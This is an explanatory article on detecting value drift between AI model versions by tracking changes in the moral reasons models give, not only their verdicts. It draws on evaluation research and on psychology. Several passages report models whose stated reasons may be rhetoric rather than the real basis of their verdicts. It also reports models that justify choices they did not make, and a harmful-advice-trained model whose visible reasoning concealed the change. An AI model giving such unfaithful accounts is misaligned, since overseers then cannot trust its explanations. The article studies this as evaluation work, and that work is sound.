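# Shifts in moral justification as an early signal of value change between AI model versions

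## How a model can keep its verdicts and change its reasons

A shift in moral justification is a change in the reasons an AI model gives for its moral judgments from one version to the next. The judgments may stay the same. For example, one version of a chatbot might say that breaking a promise to a friend is wrong because people have a duty to keep promises, while the next might say it is wrong because the friend was hurt. Comparing only the verdicts would not reveal this change.

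When a new version of a model reaches the same verdicts but gives different reasons, the difference may be an early sign that its values are changing and that a later version will answer differently. It may also be only a change in wording. Another approach is to set the explanations aside and infer from the model's choices which features of a case affect its answers.

### Where a new version comes from

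The models discussed here are large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further, usually on example answers and then on comparisons between better and worse answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report published with that model, describes post-training as aiming at the values in "Claude's constitution", Anthropic's written account of how its models should think and act.

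Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude uses the constitution to write training material, including example answers and rankings of possible answers, which Anthropic can use to train future versions. The 2026 constitution also replaced a list of standalone principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic expects a model that understands the reasons to cope better with new situations. Anthropic, at least, therefore deliberately supplies moral reasons through training.

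In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when models acquire their values during post-training. They saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout the process, asked each copy 550 value-laden questions, and had another model classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Training on example answers set most of the positions early on. On immigration, one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 within about the first 9% of the training steps. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers usually changed little, since both answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. Because the study measured only positions, a model that kept its position on immigration but changed its reasons would show zero drift.

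Providers update models after release without changing their names, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's yes-no bias halved over seven weeks while the model's recorded identifier stayed the same.

A model's answers depend on its settings as well as its trained parameters. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked normal even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With the same parameters but reasoning switched off, its answers worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A *model version* is therefore best defined as the model served at a given time, including its trained parameters and settings, whether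 or not an update changes its name.

Outsiders learn little from the developer's description of training about what has changed between versions, so they have to rely on the model's behaviour. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card for Anthropic's next release, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between that card's training summary and those in earlier cards.

### Rerunning the same cases

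Software engineers check a new version of a program with a regression test, in which they rerun a fixed set of cases after every change and look for results that differ. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends the same for language models, with a frozen set of cases that runs automatically whenever the model version or the prompt templates change.

Developers do something similar on a larger scale. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) ran 596 prompts on successive OpenAI models to see how well each followed the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, drew on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenario descriptions. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly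 for comparing models. Both sets cover much more than moral dilemmas, but a fixed list of moral cases works the same way.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when an AI system should answer, abstain or hand over to a person, compares two consecutive versions using one number, the probability that they choose different outcomes for the same request. The paper notes that this number misses changes in the content of an answer when the type of outcome stays the same. For moral cases, the number measures how often the two versions give opposite verdicts, called *verdict flips*. If there are no flips, the number is zero, even if the reasons have changed.

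Answers do change between versions. *The Moving Target* audited four families of open-source chat models over three generations each and found that results on trust-related benchmarks changed between neighbouring generations by much more than would be expected without drift. A warning before such a change would be useful.

### Verdicts, reasons, weights and margins

A *verdict* is the model's answer on a moral case, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". The model's *stated reasons* are the considerations, principles or framework it names to support the verdict, before or after giving it. They may appear in the answer or in the *visible reasoning*, also called the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer.

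*Operative reasons* are the features of a case that determine the verdict. Suppose a model condemns an act that involves a lie and a theft, and its explanation is mostly about the lie. If removing the lie leaves the verdict at "wrong" but removing the theft changes it to "not wrong", the theft was the operative reason. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasons match operative ones.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most moral tests of language models assess only the verdict. They compare this to testing a system's mathematical ability by asking it to predict how people answer. A perfect predictor would reproduce common human errors without any grasp of the subject. Their own test separates the verdict from the steps that lead to it: identifying the morally relevant features, judging how important each one is, and explaining why it matters.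 To measure the judgments of importance, they had each model distribute 100 points among the features it had named.

Those points are still stated reasons, expressed as numbers. From here on, the *weight* of a consideration means how strongly it pushes the verdict when everything else stays fixed. Researchers have to estimate weight from the model's behaviour, for instance with *paired cases*, which are two cases that differ only in one morally relevant feature. The *margin* of a case is how far it is from the point where the verdict would flip.

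Models can agree with people on most verdicts and still give different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from human annotators and seven models on 500 short moral cases. The three strongest models matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of the verdicts. In cases where someone offers an excuse for not doing a duty, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle (26.9% of all mentions). The models cited it much less, and cited harm, respect and justice more. In one of these cases, a driver says he need not pay cash at the toll booth because he stole the car. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong.

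This is a comparison of people with models, and a comparison of two versions could turn out differently. The study does contain a closer parallel. Claude and Gemini agreed with the human majority almost equally often, at 88.9% and 88.7%, yet the reasons Gemini gave lay substantially further from the human pattern. (Equal scores can hide different verdicts on particular cases, so the parallel is a loose one.)

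### Changes that leave the verdicts alone

A small formula helps to show how this can happen between versions. Suppose a model judges an act wrong when

w_harm × harm + w_promise × broken promise > 0.50

where "harm" and "broken promise" each equal 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and the two w's are the weights. Nobody should expect to find such a line inside a language model. The formula only summarises how verdicts respond to the features of a case. Let both weights start at 0.60, so that either feature is enough to make an act wrong. At least four kinds of change can then go unnoticed:

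- The model drops a principle. The weight on promises falls to zero, but an act that breaks a promise and also does harm still scores 0.60 and is still wrong. Only a broken promise without harm would expose the change.
- The model reweights a consideration. Both weights move, and every case in the set happens to stay on its own side of 0.50.
- The model adds a consideration. Disrespect, say, enters with a weight of 0.30. That is too little to make an act wrong by itself, and it only pushes acts that were already wrong further over the line.
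- An exception becomes wider. The old version excused a broken promise in an emergency, and the new one also excuses it when keeping the promise had become inconvenient. Cases with an emergency, and cases with no excuse at all, come out as before.

A dropped principle or a wider exception stays hidden when the test set has no case that depends on it. A single well-chosen case would reveal the change through a different verdict, without any study of the model's reasons, but someone has to think of that case first. Reweighting is harder to catch this way because it can leave every verdict in a broad and careful test set unchanged, unless some cases happen to fall near the boundary between verdicts.

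A consideration can also disappear simply because the model stops detecting it. When Kilov and colleagues hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Most published test cases make those features obvious, so a version that had become worse at detecting broken promises could still pass.

### Three versions of one model

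The table follows reweighting through three versions of the model in the formula. Each cell gives the score, the verdict and the margin.

| Case | Version 1 (harm 0.60, promise 0.60) | Version 2 (harm 0.75, promise 0.52) | Version 3 (harm 0.90, promise 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and a broken promise | 1.20, wrong, margin 0.70 | 1.27, wrong, margin 0.77 | 1.30, wrong, margin 0.80 |
| Harm only | 0.60, wrong, margin 0.10 | 0.75, wrong, margin 0.25 | 0.90, wrong, margin 0.40 |
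| Broken promise only | 0.60, wrong, margin 0.10 | 0.52, wrong, margin 0.02 | 0.40, not wrong, margin 0.10 |

No verdict flips between versions 1 and 2, so a regression test on the verdicts would detect no change. But the margin on the promise-only case falls from 0.10 to 0.02. In version 3 that case flips, and the model no longer classifies a broken promise that hurts nobody as wrong. The mean margin over the three cases would not have revealed the decline, because it rises from 0.30 to about 0.35 between versions 1 and 2.

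Suppose the model's explanations mention each consideration in proportion to its weight. In the case with both features, promise-keeping would make up 50% of the mentions in version 1, 41% in version 2 and 31% in version 3. The early signal is the fall from 50% to 41%, one version before the flip.

On the promise-only case, the model can cite only the promise, so its explanation reads the same in versions 1 and 2. The stated reasons change on the case with both features, even though that case has the widest margin of the three and its verdict is in no danger of flipping. Anyone using the signal would have to read it from one case and apply it to another.

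### What an early signal has to assume

For that fall in promise-talk to work as a warning, three assumptions have to hold. The sections that follow test them.

The signal works only if a model's stated reasons track the weights. If post-training had only rewarded a warmer style, the model might talk more about people getting hurt while both weights stayed at 0.60, and the alarm would be false. The weights could also change while the explanation stayed the same. Kaplan rules out asking a model whether it has drifted, because the parameters that may have changed also produce its description of itself. His experiment gives some support to the worry that explanations can miss a shift. While the trained model's answers still looked normal, its visible reasoning looked about as good, so reading it would probably not have revealed the shift either.

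The change also has to continue in the same direction. The weight on promises fell by 0.08 between versions 1 and 2, and a second fall of the same size would take it to 0.44 and flip the verdict in the promise-only case. But the next version might just as well return to 0.60. A trend across two versions is weak evidence about a third if the training has changed, and the developer may revise its guiding document or train on different data. The data can matter a good deal. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base model on two sets of example answers, one set made it mostly neutral on immigration and the other made it more supportive.

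Finally, the change must be distinguishable from noise. A model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, and its explanations can vary even when its verdict does not. The *noise floor* is the difference found when one unchanged version is tested twice. A *reason shift* is a change between versions in the stated reasons for the same cases that is larger than this floor. If two runs of version 1 could differ by nine percentage points in how often they mention promises, the fall from 50% to 41% would not be evidence of a reason shift.

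## The case for tracking the reasons a model gives

Some philosophers and computer scientists want evaluators to examine a model's reasons as well as its verdicts. Most compare models with people, or with an ideal of good reasoning, but their arguments also apply to successive versions of one model. If they are right, a shift in a model's reasons deserves attention even when its verdicts stay the same.

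### Many sets of weights fit the same verdicts

The verdicts on a test set can never determine the weights behind them, because the set holds a limited number of cases. In the formula from the previous section, a model judges an act wrong when w_harm × harm + w_promise × broken promise exceeds 0.50. If it condemns all three basic cases (a broken promise that does harm, harm alone, and a broken promise alone), we learn only that each weight is greater than 0.50. If a feature can also take the value 0.5, for a minor harm or a trivial promise, three models with different weights would judge the old cases and two new ones as follows.

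| Case | Harm 0.60, promise 0.60 | Harm 1.20, promise 0.60 | Harm 0.60, promise 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and a broken promise | 1.20, wrong | 1.80, wrong | 1.80, wrong |
| Harm only | 0.60, wrong | 1.20, wrong | 0.60, wrong |
| Broken promise only | 0.60, wrong | 0.60, wrong | 1.20, wrong |
| New: minor harm only | 0.30, not wrong | 0.60, wrong | 0.30, not wrong |
| New: trivial broken promise only | 0.30, not wrong | 0.30, not wrong | 0.60, wrong |

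All three models pass the original test but disagree on the two new cases. Adding those cases to the test would distinguish these three models, but other sets of weights would still fit the longer test. Each verdict depends only on which side of 0.50 the case's score falls, so unless a case scores exactly 0.50, very small changes to the weights leave every verdict the same. Adding more cases narrows the range of possible weights but never leaves just one set, and any two remaining sets will disagree about some possible case.

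Stated reasons could narrow the range in another way. Suppose the model's explanation gives harm twice the weight of a broken promise, and the explanation is faithful. Then w_harm = 2 × w_promise. A minor harm scores 0.5 × w_harm, which equals w_promise, and we already know from the verdict on the promise-only case that w_promise is above 0.50. So the model's verdict on a minor harm will be "wrong", though the test never included one. Predictions like this are the main thing stated reasons could add to a list of verdicts, but they fail if the explanation is unfaithful.

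Philosophers know the problem in a more general form. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) represents a moral theory by which properties of the options matter in a given context and how they matter. The paper draws attention to the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", meaning by what a theory permits, requires and forbids. Two theories can forbid exactly the same acts for different reasons, so even a complete list of verdicts would not show which theory a person holds. For an early warning, though, the limited test set is the more serious problem, because two versions that agree on 500 cases may well disagree on the next one. If they agreed on every possible case, there would be no verdict flip to warn about.

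A specific reason narrows down a model's moral view more than a general one does. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that caring about harm is compatible with very different moral views. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do. A model could move from the utilitarian view towards the Kantian one and still mention harm about as often. Anyone who tracks reasons therefore has to record how the model uses a consideration, for instance whether it lets a benefit to many people outweigh a harm to one.

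### Competence and performance

Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in the journal *Nature* in 2026. Their central distinction, as UAB Reporter (2026) describes it, is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. (UAB Reporter is the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, teaches philosophy.)

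Suppose two versions of a sales assistant both refuse to mislead a confused elderly customer. The first refuses because the customer is confused, while the second refuses because of the word "elderly", which often came shortly before a refusal in its training data. They behave the same way until a customer is just as confused but nobody mentions their age.

Haas and colleagues name three obstacles to testing for competence. One is the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Because that data includes the standard test questions and commentary on them, Haas and colleagues call for questions that do not appear in it. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

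Another obstacle is that moral judgments depend on many details at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The roadmap therefore recommends adding and removing both relevant and irrelevant details in each question. The third obstacle is pluralism, since moral standards vary across cultures and domains, and a model can also answer from several incompatible standpoints instead of a single stable one. A model that does this is harder to compare across versions, because reasons that seem new may come from a standpoint that the old version also took on some runs.

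May and his co-authors consider proof of competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This is plausible because nobody can test every situation that a widely used model will meet, and a model that responds to the relevant considerations should cope with untested ones. Competence could also decline before performance does, since a new version might keep its learned answers to familiar cases after it has stopped responding to the considerations that made those answers right.

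The facsimile problem applies to explanations as much as to verdicts, because training data are full of moral justifications and a model can reproduce one that fits. The distinction between competence and performance gives evaluators good grounds to care about the reasons that actually produce a model's verdicts, but it doesn't show that the model's stated reasons reveal them.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, do without stated reasons altogether and judge competence from behaviour. They require a model's choices to meet four conditions:

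- Rewording a case should leave the choice alone.
- Raising the stakes step by step should push the choice in one direction only.
- The model should not choose as if by tossing a coin.
- It should not pick an option when everyone involved prefers another one that is also permitted.

The study tested nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitored a chemical plant with a developing leak while under orders to wait for a legal review. No model met the conditions in all three jobs. With the stakes held constant, rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points.

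That result is a problem for anyone who relies on explanations. If a model intervenes under one wording and waits under another, and the moral facts are the same, then a purely moral explanation omits the wording that made the difference. But the four conditions cannot replace a record of reasons. Libert and colleagues describe them as a floor, with no moral content of their own. A version that always put the law first and a successor that always put safety first could both meet every condition.

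### Judging the steps separately

If competence means reaching a verdict for appropriate reasons, evaluators need to examine the steps that lead to the verdict. In their test, Kilov and colleagues ask models to identify, weigh and explain the relevant features, give an overall judgment, and name any further information that would help.

In the first experiment, 590 people compared pairs of answers to 12 published cases, one from a person and one from one of six models, without being told which was which. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five steps, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The second experiment used 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying the relevant features, and two of them also did worse at weighing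 them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest estimate for identifying features, which implies that assessors would prefer its list to the human one about 41% of the time. No model differed significantly from people at explaining why features matter or at reaching a clear conclusion.

A model can explain well the features it has noticed and still miss others. This is a reason to record each step separately when comparing versions, since failing to notice a promise and giving it less weight require different remedies.

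The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. It is also somewhat unclear what the assessors were rewarding. They rated professional philosophers no higher than laypeople on any step, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the ratings.

Another language model used as the assessor would need the same competence that the test is meant to measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by checking whether the features a model identifies stay the same under morally irrelevant changes. Running the same check on one unchanged version would add the effect of rewording to the noise floor.

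Most evaluations have not examined the models' reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one assessed verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard such as the answers of paid online workers. Only 33 prompted the models for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the verdicts were based on the justifications.

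Snoswell and colleagues think this puts too much weight on accuracy. Reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so there is often no correct answer to score against. They would instead look for an agent that gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them adequately, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. People can predict how such an agent will respond to new considerations and trust it to act on reasons it has endorsed.

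On one view, a justification has value only if it expresses considerations that the agent would treat as equally binding in similar situations. A model that condemns a lie because it breaks someone's trust should then condemn other breaches of trust. On this view, a model's stated reason leads people to expect certain judgments in similar cases, and a change in the reason changes what they expect. All 69 papers left open whether models' judgments match those expectations.

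### Reasons as part of the advice

People who ask a model for moral advice read its explanation as well as its verdict. Kierans and colleagues note that users increasingly turn to language models for such advice. May told UAB Reporter that, in recent studies, many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, including that in the newspaper column *The Ethicist*.

Two versions of a model can give the same verdict but different advice. Suppose a user asks whether to cancel on a friend at the last minute, and both versions say not to. The old version explains that promises should be kept, and the new one explains that the friend would be hurt. A user who accepts the second explanation learns that cancelling is fine when the friend would not mind, and may act on that next time without asking.

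Snoswell and colleagues also draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that people who disagree show each other respect by justifying themselves. A user who rejects a model's verdict can still weigh and dispute the reason given for it, so replacing that reason changes what the user has to argue with.

This argument does not depend on faithfulness, because users would still read the explanation, and some would follow it, even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict. For the same reason, it supports a narrower conclusion than the other arguments. It makes a shift in reasons worth reporting as a change in the model's behaviour, but gives no grounds for expecting the verdict to change later.

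### How far reasons differ when verdicts agree

Machidon and colleagues also measured how far people's reasons differed from models' reasons, and their method would work for comparing two versions of a model. They took 100 cases from each of the five parts of ETHICS, a public collection of moral test cases. The parts cover commonsense morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and virtues. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and the models received the same instructions and options.

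The available reasons depended on the type of case. Annotators who judged an act wrong in a commonsense case chose one or more of ten principles: avoiding harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, making amends, beneficence, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. For an excuse, they first chose whether the main reason was that the duty was impossible to fulfil or that the excuse was irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. If that reason was moral, they could add principles from the same list. In justice cases, they chose "deserved", "not deserved", "partial" or "not partial", or wrote a short reason of their own. For welfare and virtues, they wrote free-form explanations, which the comparison of reasons excludes.

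The comparison starts from category shares. For a group G and a type of case p, the share of reason r is the number of times the group chose r divided by the number of times it chose any reason:

P_G(r | p) = count_G(r, p) / Σ_r′ count_G(r′, p)

The deviation of a group from the human annotators, H, is the average difference in share over all the reasons available, R_p:

Deviation(G, p) = (1 / |R_p|) × Σ_r |P_G(r | p) − P_H(r | p)|

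To compare versions, an evaluator would replace H with the old version. In the example from the previous section, promise-keeping fell from 50% to 41% of mentions and harm rose from 50% to 59%, so the deviation is (0.09 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.09. If the list also contained eight principles whose shares stayed the same, the deviation would be only 0.018. The average can hide a large change in one principle, so it is sensible to inspect the individual shares too.

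The human annotators agreed with one another on verdicts about as often (0.881) as the three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) agreed with the human majority (0.883 to 0.889). Agreement on reasons was much lower. Where annotators could choose several principles, overlap is the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. If one person cites harm and respect and another cites harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is one third. For single-choice reasons, the table shows how often pairs made the same choice.

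| Reasons compared | Human to human | Human to model | Among frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main reason, excuses | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason, justice cases | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The overlap between people and models was 0.350, compared with only 0.420 among people themselves. The gap is even smaller for the principles behind excuses, at 0.265 against 0.235. People who agree on verdicts also differ widely on reasons, so citing different reasons from a particular person does not by itself make a model unusual or badly aligned. This is partly because many acts are wrong in several ways. A cruel lie is harmful, dishonest and disrespectful, and two people may pick different reasons from among these.

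The category shares are better evidence of a systematic difference, because individual quirks partly cancel out in them. When asked for their main reason for judging an excuse as they did, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). In commonsense cases, both groups cited harm most, but respect made up 25.7% of the models' mentions and 18.4% of the people's. But the human shares come from five people of broadly Central European background, and a different five might have given a somewhat different baseline.

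Frontier models from three companies also agreed with one another far more than people did. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) similarly found that, on real-life dilemmas, models relied on a narrower set of values than people did, though they matched human judgments where people largely agreed. Prompting models to consider more values substantially reduced the difference. Stated reasons can therefore change with the instructions alone, so evaluators need to keep the prompt fixed when they compare versions.

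Machidon and colleagues treat the models' reasons as expressed grounds, which people can inspect and dispute. They explicitly deny that overlap in those grounds is evidence about why a model reached its verdict. They suggest that a model with different grounds may generalise differently to new cases, but they did not test this.

### Whether shared verdicts are enough

Someone who accepts all of these findings could still ask why the reasons matter if the verdicts are acceptable. People with very different moral outlooks live together by agreeing on particular cases, and the legal scholar Sunstein argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that this is often a strength. Participants in a well-functioning legal system tend to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, while leaving the fundamental principle open. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to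 something more particular. Sunstein thinks this promotes social stability and helps diverse people respect one another. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he finds the same practice outside the law, especially in democratic discussion.

Two judges might agree that a landlord must return a deposit because the tenant left the flat undamaged, even though one ultimately cares about the welfare of tenants and the other about keeping agreements. They can decide the case without resolving that difference. If judges may do this, there seems to be little reason to require two versions of a model to share a moral theory.

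The objection holds against one way of tracking reasons. An evaluator who raised the alarm whenever a model switched from the language of duty to that of welfare would be demanding more agreement than people ask of each other. But Sunstein describes agreement on both results and low-level explanations. The two judges share the reason that the flat was undamaged, which will also settle many later disputes about deposits. Two model versions that share only their verdicts agree on less. Sunstein's account therefore favours tracking specific considerations, such as whether an excuse is relevant to a duty, over tracking the names of moral theories.

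Two judges who reach the same ruling for different reasons can be relied on to agree only while new cases resemble the old ones. If the next landlord never agreed to return the deposit, the judge who cares about agreements loses her main reason for ordering its return, while the judge who cares about tenants' welfare still has hers. In court, the two sides argue the point, and the judge who loses can write a dissent. But when one model version replaces another, the user normally sees only the new answer, with no indication that the old version would have answered differently.

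New cases are also common in practice, because people seldom need advice on questions with obvious answers, and they bring details that no test author thought of. Training experiments that alter a model's reasons can provide direct evidence of how often such a change leads to different verdicts on these cases. Establishing whether the reasons change before the verdicts do also requires evidence on timing.

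Even before those results are in, tracking reasons could help evaluators choose what to test. An evaluator who sees promise-keeping fall from 50% to 41% of mentions can write new cases in which only a promise is at stake, vary how serious the promise is, and run both versions on them. If the explanations were faithful, these tests may find a disagreement that the original set missed. Misleading explanations would lead only to a few wasted tests. In the earlier example, a broken promise nine tenths as serious as the original one scores 0.54 in version 1 and 0.47 in version 2, so its verdict flips one version earlier than that of the promise-only case in the original test.

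## The case that a model's stated reasons are rhetoric

Sceptics think a model's moral explanations are rhetoric, meaning text that makes a verdict sound well founded without showing what produced it. On this view, if promise-keeping falls from 50% to 41% of mentions, the new version may only be writing in a different style. The sceptics draw on research into how people explain their own choices and on an argument about what training rewards.

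### How people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one of their experiments, which Wu (2026) describes in *Aligning to Illusions*, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. Instead, they cited differences they thought they saw between the pairs.

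Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, without observing the process that led to the choice. Their explanations are right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If models do something similar, their explanations will look accurate in ordinary cases, where the harm that decides the verdict is also the obvious one to mention, but will be wrong when the verdict depends on something unexpected.

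People can also miss a change in their own views. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely moved towards the essay's position, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. Kaplan gives a similar reason for not asking a model whether it has drifted.

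Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, applied this scepticism to morality. He argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people construct reasons afterwards if asked. His main example is a story about a brother and sister who decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They then mention inbreeding or emotional harm, which the story rules out, and many end by saying that they can't explain why but just know it is wrong. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding. Haidt compares the person giving reasons to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge searching for the truth.

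Haidt limits his claim by allowing that private reasoning can override a weak intuition, and that one person's arguments can trigger new intuitions in another. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, goes further and argues that earlier reasoning may shape later automatic judgments. Something similar could happen in a model whose training material included moral reasons. A justification written after the verdict might then still describe the reasons that formed it, but those reasons would have had their effect only during training.

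People will even give reasons for positions they never took. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email, for example, now appeared to want it permitted. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed position, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view. People missed almost a third of the reversals even when their rating had been at the end of the scale.

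Hall and colleagues think this partly supports Haidt, but they also point out that if people had strong gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. They suggest that argument plays a larger part in moral judgment than it does in theories based on feeling.

### Reasons that people hold but do not give

The main reply to the work on dumbfounding is that people did have reasons for condemning Julie and Mark, but the interview discouraged them from giving those reasons. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences averaged 20.

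In a second study, they interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons the disapproving students picked from a list fell from 2.04 to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason. All 21 still expected bad consequences. Most of those asked about the inconsistency said they had felt pressured to answer as if there had been no harm.

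A third study, of 53 students, looked for people who truly had no reason to object. Fourteen believed that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody gets hurt. Only four of them had condemned the act, and after an interview only one still condemned it without being able to resolve the contradiction.

These results weaken Haidt's example, but they do little to support tracking stated reasons. The students' verdicts and beliefs about harm held steady while their stated reasons almost disappeared, because the conversation had made some reasons unwelcome. Training that discouraged a model from giving certain kinds of answer could have the same effect.

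### What training rewards

Findings about people are weak evidence about language models, which work differently. Wu tested the parallel more directly by asking fifteen models to choose the better of two AI answers and explain why. The experimenter then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%.

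The models could reread their own explanations, which made a false claim about their choice easy to spot. When they had given a choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%, although six models still rejected nearly all of them. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first criticised an answer as unhelpful, then praised it as focused and relevant after the false claim. The study did not cover moral cases. It shows that some models will justify a choice they did not make, but not how often they do so when nobody misleads them.

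The sceptics' argument about training applies only to models. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, point out that human raters and AI judges reward answers they find ethically appropriate, which favours answers that invoke human rights, universal principles and harm reduction. A model can therefore learn to use this vocabulary whenever it faces a moral dilemma, whether or not the principles affect its verdict. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism".

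A formula shows how the vocabulary could change by itself. Developers often train a reward model, which learns from raters' choices to score answers. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose each score is the sum of a part for the verdict, v, and a part for the wording, s. If both answers condemn the same lie, v cancels out and the difference between their scores is s_A − s_B. If A's wording scores 1 point higher, raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. Because the verdicts are the same, this comparison can only train the reward model to favour one wording over another. Such pairs are probably common, since Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values.

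In real training, the same parameters produce the verdict and the wording, so changing one may also change the other. The argument shows that a model's stated reasons could change while whatever decides the case stays the same. Kasat and colleagues assert that training has this effect, but they do not test it because they compare finished models and never train one.

### Thirteen models on Kohlberg's scale

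Kasat and colleagues tested whether models' explanations look like human moral reasoning. They used the six stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who gave people dilemmas and classified how they reasoned about them. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. The table gives an invented example of a reason at each stage, and the typical human shares and the model shares that Kasat and colleagues report.

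| Stage | Main concern | A reason for stealing the drug | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | Heinz will get into trouble if he lets her die | about 5% | 0% |
| 2 | Self-interest | Heinz needs his wife | about 10% | 1% |
| 3 | Social expectations | A good husband would do it | about 15% | 3% |
| 4 | Rules and duties | Marriage vows oblige him to care for her | about 50% | 10% |
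| 5 | Abstract principles | Her right to life outweighs a right to property | about 15% | 55% |
| 6 | Universal ethics | Anyone, in anyone's place, would have to put a life first | about 5% | 31% |

Kohlberg called stages 1 and 2 preconventional, 3 and 4 conventional, and 5 and 6 postconventional. His scale assigns a stage based on the reason a person states, whatever their verdict. Someone at stage 4 could also say that Heinz must not steal because society depends on people obeying the law.

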